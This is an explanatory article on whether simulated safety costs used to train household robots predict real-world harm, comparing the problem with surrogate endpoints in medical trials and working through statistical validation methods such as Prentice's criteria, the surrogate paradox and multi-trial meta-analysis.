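# When a simulated safety cost is a trustworthy stand-in for real-world harm

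## What a simulated safety cost measures, and what it is meant to predict

A simulated safety cost is the total of the penalties that a simulator adds up while a robot, vehicle or other automated system runs inside it. The developer decides in advance which events count as unsafe, such as a collision or a speed above some limit, and the simulator adds a penalty each time one occurs. Developers train systems to keep this total low and use it to compare finished systems. Many then treat a lower total as a sign that the system will injure fewer people and break fewer things after deployment. The simulated total, which a computer can measure overnight, stands in for harm that is slow, expensive or dangerous to measure. Medical researchers do much the same when they judge a drug by a blood marker before they know whether patients live longer. They call such a marker a surrogate endpoint, and they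 have decades of experience with markers that did and did not predict patients' outcomes.

### A household robot and its penalties

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a household robot using such a cost. It started from SPOC, an existing model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and ran it in AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors, with a stock of 150,000 computer-generated houses. The robot had to find an object somewhere in the house, pick up an object from a fixed position, or do both in turn. The robot's *policy*, the rule that turns its observations into its next action, is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights over many attempts. Training uses a *reward*, which the simulator gives only when the robot succeeds, to steer the policy towards finishing the task, and a *cost* to steer it away from unsafe events.

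Zhang and colleagues defined one cost for the robot's own hardware and another for the objects around it. The robot cost is 1 for every time step in which the robot collides with anything on a list of forbidden objects, which are those that would damage it. The object cost is 1 if a single object shifts or turns past a set threshold between one time step and the next, 2 if two or more do, and 0 otherwise. A robot that leans on a door frame for ten steps therefore incurs a robot cost of 10, while one that rams the frame at speed and bounces off incurs 1. Sweeping five things off a table in one step incurs the same object cost as sweeping off two, and moving a cushion incurs the same cost as moving a knife.

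After training, the robot's total safety cost in simulation was on average 83.58% lower than with FLaRe, the best earlier method, which trains for task success and ignores safety. Task success also improved by 3.85%.

Researchers in this field have long measured safety cost by counting one unit for each time step with a violation. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) defines the cost of an episode this way, as its number of violations, in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated navigation tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same kind of training, still uses yes-or-no penalties for breaking a speed limit, leaving a permitted region or touching the ground with the wrong limb, but it also has penalties that grow, for example with how deep the robot goes into a hazardous area. None of these penalties is measured in injuries or money.

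### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal model behind this kind of training is the constrained Markov decision process. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, set out a standard version. At time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which covers such things as where the robot and the furniture are and how fast they are moving. The policy, written $\pi$, picks an action $a_t$. The dynamics, written $p$, give the probability of each possible next state. A reward function $r(s,a)$ and a cost function $c(s,a)$ attach a number to each pair of state and action, and each run begins in a state drawn from a distribution $\rho$. The developer then wants to solve

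$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward and $C(\pi)$ the expected total cost:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over starting states and over the randomness during a run. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later events count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at the start adds 1 to the total, while the same collision at step 100 adds about 0.37. The sum $J(\pi)$ has the same form, with $r$ in place of $c$. The developer chooses the limit $d$.

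Because $C(\pi)$ is an average, a policy can meet the limit and still have some terrible runs. Leaving discounting aside, a robot that collides twenty times in one run out of twenty, and never otherwise, has the same expected cost as a robot that collides exactly once in every run. Zhang and colleagues began with a stricter requirement, zero cost in every run. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method they used, cannot solve that problem directly, so they limited the average cost instead. Their algorithm applies a penalty to each unit of cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and alternates between updating the policy and updating the penalty. They set the limit at 20% of the cost at which FLaRe had settled on the same task. That is a sensible engineering target, but it is based on an earlier robot's record rather than on how much damage a household would tolerate.

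Cost has to be reported alongside reward because a robot that does nothing has no collisions. In *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household handling tasks, several off-the-shelf policies broke no safety rule in 78 to 83% of their runs but completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. In between half and four-fifths of the "safe" runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. Further training on safe demonstrations made the robots more active. For one policy, SmolVLA, the share of runs with a violation then rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, even though it fell among runs in which the robot engaged with the task. A raw cost therefore depends on both how much a robot does and how carefully it does it.

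### Simulated cost, real cost and harm

The formula for $C(\pi)$ applies whether the policy runs in a simulator or in the real world. As and colleagues treat the two as decision processes with the same states, actions, rewards, costs, discount factor and starting distribution, but different dynamics. The *simulated cost* is $C(\pi)$ under the simulator's dynamics, and the *real cost* is $C(\pi)$ under the true dynamics, with the same penalties counted in the same way while the policy runs on a physical robot. The model has no symbol for *harm*, which is the injury, damage or loss that follows deployment, whether or not anyone wrote a penalty for it.

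Simulated cost mispredicts real cost when the simulator misstates how often the counted events occur, which may happen because its friction or motor response is slightly off. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot policies that combine vision and language, also lists sensor noise, mechanical wear and communication delay among the things simulators model badly or leave out. Simulated cost can understate real cost even when developers average it over many simulators with varied physical settings, according to As and colleagues, who derive an upper bound on the real cost from the size of the mismatch. Omission is harder to correct than inaccuracy. For example, a simulated house with no toddler in it will never record a collision with a toddler. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned simulators, points out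 that a planner may predict no violations and still be unsafe because the model lacks the event in question.

Even if a simulator predicts real cost perfectly, that cost can be a poor measure of harm. Suppose that in a thousand runs one robot bumps the furniture ten times and never touches a person, while another bumps the furniture twice and a person twice. With a penalty of 1 per collision, the second robot has the lower cost, 4 against 10, but most families would prefer the first. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in runs without collisions. A robot that passes a baby gets the same score as one that passes a trash bin, although the baby calls for more room and a lower speed. When Bae and colleagues swapped obstacles while keeping the route and room fixed, the policies they tested did not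 consistently adjust their distance and speed to suit the obstacle.

Penalties can also exaggerate harm. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) gives the example of a robot that brushes the mattress while fetching something from a bed, which a strict contact count would score as unsafe. By contrast, *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) observes that most simulators do not model damage at all, so a robot may crush, overheat or soak an object and still appear to succeed. A developer who knows only the total cannot tell which of these errors is larger. Wang and colleagues make the general point that "a simulated cost violation is not an observed physical injury".

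### How much safety evidence comes from simulators

Most safety benchmarks for robot policies rely on simulation. Li and colleagues summarise 17 representative ones, and 15 use simulation only. The other two, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, also use physical robots, but they test whether an attacker can talk a robot into doing something dangerous. So none of the 17 measures accidents during ordinary operation on hardware. Peng and colleagues compare 12 benchmarks, including their own, and find no real-robot test in 8. The two lists overlap and use terms slightly differently (Li and colleagues classify ASIMOV as a simulation benchmark, while Peng and colleagues describe it as a test with text and images), so the counts are better evidence that hardware tests are scarce than evidence about the quality of the simulators.

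Money and time explain much of this. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) estimates that statistically meaningful tests of policies that perform many tasks would take hundreds of thousands of expensive real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) calls real-world evaluation the gold standard, but reports that robot manipulation researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 trials. That is too few to measure the rate of rare accidents. A robot that completes 30 trials without a violation could still, at the usual 95% confidence, have a true violation rate of almost 10% per trial. Simulation can supply millions of trials, but they are useful only if the violations counted in them help predict real-world harm.

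### Three claims of different strength

How accurate a simulated safety cost must be depends on the decision it informs. The weakest useful claim is that, of two policies, the one with the lower simulated cost will also be safer in reality. This ranking is all a developer needs to choose which candidate to improve further or which to test on a physical robot when testing time is scarce. The ranking can be right even if the simulated costs are far from the real ones. For example, if every simulated collision corresponded to three real ones, the order of the policies would not change. Ranking mistakes also do fairly little harm, as long as real tests follow.

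A claim about size is a prediction of how much better the safer policy will be. This matters whenever greater safety involves a trade-off, such as a slower robot, an extra sensor or a delayed launch. A buyer might accept that trade-off for an 84% cut in breakages but not for a 10% cut, and can't distinguish the two cases with a simulator that is reliable only for ranking policies.

The strongest claim is that real harm lies below a stated limit. People who let a robot into homes, insure it or license it rely on a claim like this. A percentage reduction cannot establish it, since a cut of 83.58% leaves 16.42% of a starting level that nobody may have measured in a real house. The claim needs correct absolute numbers at both steps, from simulated cost to real cost and from real cost to harm, and it has to cover harm from events that no one thought to penalise. Even the mathematical guarantee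 from As and colleagues limits only real cost, $C(\pi) \le d$ under the true dynamics, and does not bound harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's predictions, about the plans chosen with it, about executed behaviour, and about sustained operation through updates and degraded sensors, and they warn that good results at one level do not imply good results at another. A limit on harm over years of use therefore needs evidence of sustained operation, which few robot studies collect.

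Peng and colleagues ran three policies in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, in approximately matched scenes. They tested twelve combinations of policy, task and test condition, with 30 runs of each in both settings. On safe completion, the share of runs that finish the task without a violation, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on hardware every time, and the rates correlated at 0.88. On the violation rate, the correlation was 0.09, and the order from simulation held on hardware in only two of six cases. So even the ranking claim failed for the violation rate, which is closer to a safety cost than safe completion is. Task success alone correlated at 0.91, which may explain the agreement on safe completion. The study is small, and Peng and colleagues call it an initial one. A human operator judged the hardware runs while software judged the simulated ones, and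 that difference alone could have lowered the agreement on violations.

### The medical name for the problem

High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. Doctors treat it to prevent a stroke that might happen years later, but they check the treatment by measuring the patient's blood pressure again after a few weeks. In clinical trials, the stroke is the *true endpoint*, the outcome that matters, and blood pressure is a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for it. The surrogate is useful because a few hundred patients and a few weeks are enough to show that a drug lowers blood pressure, while showing that it prevents strokes takes thousands of patients and several years. For the main classes of blood-pressure drugs, researchers eventually ran the long trials too, and patients on the drugs did have fewer strokes.

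Medicine has the longest record of checking such substitutions because it has had both the motive and the data. Regulators approve some drugs on surrogate evidence, so a bad surrogate can lead millions of people to take a useless or dangerous drug. Large trials assign patients to treatments at random, measure the surrogate, and then count strokes and deaths in the same patients. Companies also tend to develop many drugs of one type, so statisticians can compare the effect on the surrogate with the effect on the outcome across trials. Statisticians have proposed formal tests of surrogates since the late 1980s. Robotics has very little such data so far, since serious injuries are rare and few groups have measured simulated cost, real cost and harm for the same policies.

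The analogy is closest for the step from real safety cost to harm. Like a blood-pressure reading taken from a patient, a collision count taken from a robot in a real kitchen is a direct measurement that may or may not predict the outcome. A simulated collision count comes from a model of the robot and the kitchen, so a developer who relies on it first needs evidence that the model would produce the same count as the real kitchen, and then evidence that the count predicts harm.

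## Testing a surrogate within a single trial

Statisticians can check a surrogate with data from a single trial if the trial recorded both the surrogate and the true endpoint for every patient. They write $Z$ for the treatment (0 for the old drug or a placebo, 1 for the new drug), $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true endpoint. In a comparison of two robot policies, $Z$ is the policy, $S$ is the number of violations in a scene and $T$ is the harm in that scene. A scene is one starting situation, such as a particular kitchen with the robot at the door.

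### Prentice's definition and criteria

Most later work starts from a definition that the biostatistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed. $S$ is a surrogate for $T$ if a test of whether the treatment has no effect on $S$ is also a valid test of whether it has no effect on $T$. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, put this in symbols:

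$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T).$$

Here $f(S)$ is the distribution of the surrogate over all patients, and $f(S \mid Z)$ is its distribution among patients on a given treatment. If the two are equal, the treatment has no effect on the surrogate. The double arrow means that a treatment with no effect on one endpoint has no effect on the other. The definition does not restrict the size or direction of an effect. Prentice considered requiring a quantitative link but chose a yes-or-no one because it would be much easier to apply.

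The definition ties a surrogate to particular treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs, as Prentice notes, but is unlikely to do so for two cholesterol drugs. Likewise, a collision count might be a fair way to compare two route planners but useless for comparing two grip strengths, since a robot can crush a cup without colliding with anything.

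Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so statisticians use four criteria that they can examine in one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1)\quad f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S) \\
&(2)\quad f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T) \\
&(3)\quad f(T \mid S) \neq f(T) \\
&(4)\quad f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)
\end{aligned}
$$

The treatment changes the surrogate (1) and the true endpoint (2), and the surrogate helps to predict the true endpoint (3). Under (4), anyone who already knows a patient's $S$ learns nothing more about $T$ from knowing which treatment the patient had. The reason (4) matters is visible in an identity that holds for any trial:

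$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS.$$

Under criterion (4), the first factor does not depend on $Z$. If the treatment also has no effect on $S$, the second factor does not depend on $Z$ either, so the treatment cannot affect $T$. A treatment that changes the outcome $T$ must therefore change the surrogate $S$.

*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that the reverse does not follow from (4) alone, because a drug may change the surrogate without changing the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, constructed an example with 500 patients on each treatment and a surrogate that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The risk of a bad outcome at those values is 20%, 50% and 80%, whichever treatment the patient had. The new treatment shrinks the middle group from 300 patients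 to 100 and enlarges each of the others by 100. The surrogate's distribution changes a great deal, but the changes in risk cancel out, and 56% of patients have a bad outcome under either treatment. If a surrogate has only two values, (3) and (4) rule out this kind of cancelling. Violation counts have many values, and a new policy could easily produce both more runs with no violations and more runs with very many.

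Criterion (4) is also very demanding because it excludes every route from treatment to outcome that bypasses the surrogate. Prentice discusses cancer trials that use tumour disappearance as a surrogate for survival. The criterion fails if one of the drugs is toxic enough to kill patients, and it can fail if the drugs differ in how often they shrink a tumour without eliminating it. It would also fail for a robot policy that halves the number of collisions but drives faster, so that each remaining collision does more damage. Prentice later wrote that an early surrogate conveys direct information about the true endpoint "only in very special circumstances" (quoted in Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004, *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*). *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, calls the criteria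 conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

Even where (4) is true, a trial cannot prove it. The usual test assumes that $Z$ has no effect on $T$ once $S$ is known, and looks for evidence against that assumption. Finding none may just mean that the trial was small. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on a reading chart within a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. Interferon was harmful, with 54% of patients on it losing at least three lines by one year, against 38% on placebo. The odds ratio (the odds of this loss on interferon divided by the odds on placebo) was 1.93. After adjustment for the surrogate, it fell to 1.44, with a p-value of 0.34.

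The surrogate passes by the usual rule because the remaining effect is not statistically significant. But the estimate is 1.44, some way from 1, which would mean no remaining effect. Among patients whose sight had held up at six months, 9 of 65 on placebo and 9 of 40 on interferon went on to lose three lines by one year. These numbers are compatible with a surrogate that captures all the damage and with one that misses a good deal of it.

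### The proportion explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, suggested estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for. Let $\beta$ be the effect of treatment on the true endpoint, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

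$PE$ is 1 if adjustment removes the whole effect and 0 if it makes no difference. Freedman and colleagues proposed accepting a surrogate when the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for $PE$ is above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

Their example was a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Adjusting for cholesterol after one year cut the drug's estimated effect on heart disease from −0.261 to −0.131 (on a logarithmic scale), so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the effect. The confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so even a trial this large and long could show only that cholesterol explained some of the benefit.

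Freedman and colleagues concluded that the method needs a treatment effect at least four times its standard error; in the cholestyramine trial, the effect was about twice its standard error. By their calculations, even a surrogate that explained the whole treatment effect would have at most a 73% chance of passing the 0.75 threshold in a trial with an effect of eight standard errors. Buyse and Molenberghs question whether anyone still needs the surrogate once a trial has measured the effect on the true endpoint that precisely.

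Despite its name, the proportion explained can be negative or larger than 1. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, show why for endpoints with a normal distribution. Write $\alpha$ for the effect of treatment on the surrogate, and $\gamma_Z$ for the difference in $T$ that goes with a one-unit difference in $S$ between patients on the same treatment. Then $\beta_S = \beta - \gamma_Z\,\alpha$, and so

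$$PE = \frac{\gamma_Z\,\alpha}{\beta}.$$

This ratio can fall below 0 or above 1. Its numerator is the effect predicted from the surrogate, and its denominator is the actual effect. In two ovarian cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed, with time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival, the predicted effect exceeded the actual one, giving a "proportion" of 1.34. In a schizophrenia trial that compared two dosing schedules of the same drug, it was −0.94, with an infinitely wide confidence interval, because neither endpoint differed much between the schedules. The ratio also depends on the measuring instrument. If a better instrument halved the random spread of $S$ without changing either treatment effect or the correlation, $PE$ would double.

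### The relative effect and the adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the proportion explained with two numbers. The *relative effect* is the effect of treatment on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate,

$$RE = \frac{\beta}{\alpha},$$

and the *adjusted association* is the strength of the link between $S$ and $T$ among patients on the same treatment. For normally distributed endpoints it is the correlation $\rho_Z$, and for yes-or-no endpoints they use an odds ratio. The relative effect is the number a developer wants, because multiplying it by the change in violations gives the expected change in harm. The adjusted association shows how well one patient's surrogate predicts the same patient's outcome.

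In the eye trial, the relative effect was 0.94, close to the perfect value of 1, but its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The adjusted association was an odds ratio of 18.5, with an interval from 8.9 to 38.8, so the link within patients was clearly strong. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval for the relative effect would have narrowed to between 0.73 and 1.20.

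A second problem is that a single trial, however many patients it enrolls, gives only one value of $\alpha$ and one of $\beta$, which is one point on a graph. Using the relative effect to predict what the next drug will do assumes that the next drug's point lies on the straight line through this one and the origin. Molenberghs and colleagues argue that researchers can't check this assumption without several trials, or at least several groups of patients, which is why later methods pool evidence from many trials.

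Even a modest trial can estimate the adjusted association well, but this association compares different patients on the same treatment. It does not show how changing the treatment would affect the same patients. Robots in cluttered homes have more collisions and do more damage than robots in tidy ones, so collisions and damage will correlate strongly across homes. That correlation comes from the clutter, which a new policy does not change. Alonso and colleagues write that a finding about individuals "does not imply anything about trial-level surrogacy".

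High statistical precision can make this worse. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* examines an earlier calculation for breast cancer, in which predictors of death would give nearly three times as much information about a treatment's effect on mortality as the deaths themselves. The arithmetic is correct if Prentice's criterion holds, because the criterion treats everything the predictors leave out as noise. The paper takes this odd result as a sign that the criterion is at fault. Similarly, a million simulated collisions give a very narrow confidence interval for simulated collisions, but not for real-world harm.

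### A policy that cuts violations and raises harm

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. It can happen without strange assumptions. Suppose simulated and real violations agree perfectly, and a new policy makes a household robot keep further away from furniture. In 80% of scenes, this prevents two bumps, each worth 1 unit of harm. In the other 20%, it pushes the robot towards a hot stove, which adds three violations worth 10 units each. On average, the policy reduces violations by 1 per scene but increases harm by 4.4 units.

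| Scenes | Share | Harm per violation | Violations, old → new | Harm, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| Hot stove | 20% | 10 | 4 → 7 | 40 → 70 |
| Average | | | 3.2 → 2.2 | 10.4 → 14.8 |

Mean violations fall by 1.0 and mean harm rises by 4.4. The starting counts of 3 and 4 do not affect these changes, but they make the surrogate look excellent. Within each policy, the correlation between violations and harm is exactly 1. With equal numbers of runs under each policy, the adjusted association is 0.95. The surrogate also meets all four criteria above. The policy changes the distributions of violations and harm, and violations predict harm. A scene with 1, 3, 4 or 7 violations always has 1, 3, 40 or 70 units of harm, respectively, so knowing the policy as well does not improve the prediction of harm.

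The relative effect is −4.4 and the proportion explained is about −2.8, and a developer who saw either number would notice a problem. But calculating either one requires harm data for the new policy, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

Some algebra shows where the reversal comes from. Let $\Delta S$ be the change in violations in a scene and $w$ the harm per violation there. Then

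$$\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta S] = \mathbb{E}[w]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta S] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta S).$$

The average violation is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units if every scene counts equally, so the first term is 2.8 × (−1.0) = −2.8, the benefit a developer would expect from the averages. The covariance is +7.2 because the policy adds violations where they are most harmful, and the sum is +4.4. With these numbers, harm rises when stove scenes make up more than 6.25% of all scenes, while total violations still fall as long as stove scenes make up less than 40%.

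### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Chen and colleagues showed that a surrogate can satisfy any of three established sets of criteria and still produce the paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the same warning about both main causal approaches to validation. So a developer who wants to rule out a reversal has to look for its causes directly. In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for this purpose, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out.

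VanderWeele asked whether the treatment might worsen the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. In the example it does not, since all the harm comes from violations. He also asked whether the link between surrogate and outcome might be due to confounding, meaning a common cause of both. In the example it partly is. An extra violation causes harm in every scene, but the stove distorts the estimate. Under the old policy, scenes with 4 violations have 37 more units of harm than scenes with 3, although no single violation adds more than 10. Another question was whether the treatment might change the surrogate for different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome. This is what goes wrong in the example, because the policy removes violations where they hardly matter and adds them where they matter a lot.

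The answers rest on judgement, and somebody who had not thought of stoves would have answered "probably not" all three times. Chen and colleagues looked for conditions that give a guarantee. They began with a *strong surrogate*, one that carries the treatment's entire effect on the outcome, and asked when it is also a *consistent* one, which avoids the paradox. For violations and harm, it is enough that three things hold together:

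- the policy affects harm only through violations;
- in every type of scene, more violations never mean less harm;
- in every type of scene, the new policy does not make high counts more likely, whatever number one takes as high.

Harm then cannot rise in any type of scene, so average harm cannot rise either if the mix of scenes stays the same. The mix could change after deployment if owners trusted the new robot enough to let it into the nursery. The example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because violations near a stove rise from 4 to 7.

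The third condition is the most useful in practice because a developer can check it without harm data, by counting simulated violations separately for each type of scene. The types have to be narrow enough, though, because a "kitchens" category that mixed hot stoves with cold ones could show an overall fall in violations and hide the increase near hot stoves. Failing the condition also does not prove that harm will rise. If stoves were present in only 5% of scenes, violations near them would still go up, but mean harm would fall by 0.4.

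Other work tries to rely more on data and less on judgement. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test, because they involve only observed quantities. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* estimates for which kinds of patient a surrogate is strong, using haemoglobin A1c, a long-term blood-sugar marker, as a surrogate for fasting blood sugar. A similar analysis of robot data could identify the types of scene in which violations are a poor guide to harm, but it would need harm measurements from each type.

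### Principal stratification, and what a simulator can add

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin took a different approach called principal stratification. It starts from the idea, explained in *Informed decision‐making*, that each patient in a two-treatment trial has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, and that the trial reveals only one of them. The same is true of the surrogate, whose value for a patient would be $S(0)$ on the old treatment and $S(1)$ on the new one. Frangakis and Rubin group patients by the pair $(S(0), S(1))$ and call each group a *principal stratum*.

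*Hard, harder, hardest* divides the strata into those where the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged, $S(0) = S(1)$, and those where the treatment changes it. With a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in the first class and some effect in the second. For the first class, Frangakis and Rubin required that the treatment have no effect on the outcome if it has none on the surrogate, which they called causal necessity.

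The household example produces the paradox even though it satisfies causal necessity, since equal violations in a scene always mean equal harm. Comparing the strata locates the problem in the (4, 7) stratum, where harm rises by 30. In the (3, 1) stratum, which contains the ordinary scenes, harm falls by 2.

Doctors cannot sort patients this way directly, because they never see what the old drug would have done to the blood pressure of a patient who took the new one. They have to estimate the strata using further assumptions. In a simulator, a developer can run the old policy, reset to the same starting state and random seed, and run the new one, which gives both $S(0)$ and $S(1)$ for every scene. But if all the random events share one stream of random numbers, the same pedestrian may take a different path in the second run merely because the robot's different behaviour used up the numbers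 in a different order. Giving each source of chance its own stream prevents this.

In each real scene, harm can be observed under only one policy, because nobody can replay an evening in a real kitchen with the other. A developer could still randomly assign the two policies to real homes, record the starting situation each time, and later simulate both policies from it. Each real scene would then have a simulated pair such as (3, 1) or (4, 7), and the developer could compare real harm under the two policies among scenes with the same pair. This comparison is fair even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the pair depends only on the situation before the robot moved. But an inaccurate simulator's pairs no longer separate the scenes in which the policy changes real violations from those in which it doesn't. The design also needs enough real injuries or breakages in each group, and for serious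 injuries that could take a very large number of homes.

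## Testing a surrogate across many trials

With data from ten or twenty trials, statisticians can plot each drug's effect on the true endpoint against its effect on the surrogate, one point per trial, and see how closely the points follow a line. A developer who has updated a robot's policy many times could do the same with each update's effects on real-world harm and simulated cost.

### The two-stage method

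Buyse and colleagues set out the standard method in 2000. The first stage estimates the effects in each trial separately. For patient $j$ in trial $i$,

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}.$$

Here $\mu_{Si}$ and $\mu_{Ti}$ are the averages on the old treatment, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the new treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint. The $\varepsilon$ terms are the gaps between one patient's results and the averages for that patient's treatment. The second stage takes the pair $(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$ from every trial and fits a line:

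$$\beta_i = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \alpha_i + e_i.$$

The slope $\lambda_1$ serves the same purpose as the relative effect, but is estimated from many points instead of one. The intercept $\lambda_0$ is the expected effect on the true outcome when a treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged. It should be zero under Prentice's definition.

Each stage also produces an R-squared, a number between 0 and 1:

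$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}}, \qquad R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}}.$$

In the first formula, $d_{aa}$ and $d_{bb}$ are the variances of the two effects across trials, and $d_{ab}$ is their covariance. This trial-level R-squared measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The second formula gives the individual-level R-squared, which concerns single patients. It uses the variances and covariance of the $\varepsilon$ terms and equals the square of the adjusted association.

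Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four ovarian cancer trials, with time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival. Four trials give too few points to fit a line well, so they split the two larger trials by hospital and obtained 50 units. The R-squared was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level, and they accepted the surrogate. They also split the interferon eye trial into 36 centres. There the R-squared was 0.69 at the trial level and 0.48 at the individual level, too low for sight at six months to replace sight at one year.

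### Errors in the estimated effects

The points on the graph are estimates, and their errors can distort the correlation in either direction. Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, describes the problem with a ratio $\kappa$ for each endpoint, the variance of the estimation errors divided by the variance of the true effects across trials. If $\rho_e$ is the correlation between the errors on the two endpoints, the correlation that researchers observe is

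$$\frac{R_{\text{trial}} + \rho_e\sqrt{\kappa_S\,\kappa_T}}{\sqrt{(1+\kappa_S)(1+\kappa_T)}}.$$

Drug trials measure both endpoints in the same patients. If healthier patients happen to get the new drug, the trial will overestimate its effect on both endpoints, so the correlation between the two estimation errors, $\rho_e$, is high. It was between 0.75 and 0.85 in ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer that Burzykowski tabulates. When the errors are much larger than the true effects on both endpoints, the observed correlation approaches $\rho_e$, and a useless surrogate can look good.

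A simulator has the opposite problem. Simulated runs and real accidents are separate data, so $\rho_e$ should be about zero, and a developer can bring $\kappa_S$ close to zero by running more simulations. But $\kappa_T$ is large when harm is rare. If the error variance for harm is eight times the variance of the true effects, a true correlation of 0.9 will look like 0.3. Statisticians can correct for this by using each trial's standard errors to separate the error variance from the true variance. Developers need this correction most when the errors are larger than the differences between trials, but it is also unstable then.

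In the colorectal trials, the correction raised the trial-level R-squared from 0.93 to 0.98. Which trials are included matters far more. One trial of 148 patients had an effect on progression more than three times as large as that of any other trial. Excluding it lowers the uncorrected R-squared from 0.93 to 0.55 and the slope from 0.82 to 0.57.

### Strong for patients, weak for treatments

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, discuss two surrogates in early breast cancer that both predict individual outcomes well. One is complete response, meaning that surgeons find no remaining cancer after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of relapse or death than those without. Yet the trial-level R-squared was 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so how much a drug raised the rate of complete response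 barely predicted how much it reduced relapse and death.

The other surrogate is the time until relapse or death, which stands in for survival in patients with HER2-positive tumours. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, the individual-level correlation was 0.90 and the trial-level R-squared was 0.85, after the researchers left out one outlying trial. About 20% of patients had relapsed or died after 6 years, but it took 13 years for 20% to die, so using this surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

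Patients with milder disease do better on both measures whatever the drug, which partly explains the first result. Buyse, Saad and colleagues consider another cause more important. Doctors who see that a tumour has survived may prescribe stronger treatment after surgery, which can offset the disadvantage of the weaker first drug. Robot developers may similarly respond to a high collision count by adding a speed limit or a human supervisor. The policy with the worse simulated cost may then cause no more harm than the better one, even if both simulated costs were accurate.

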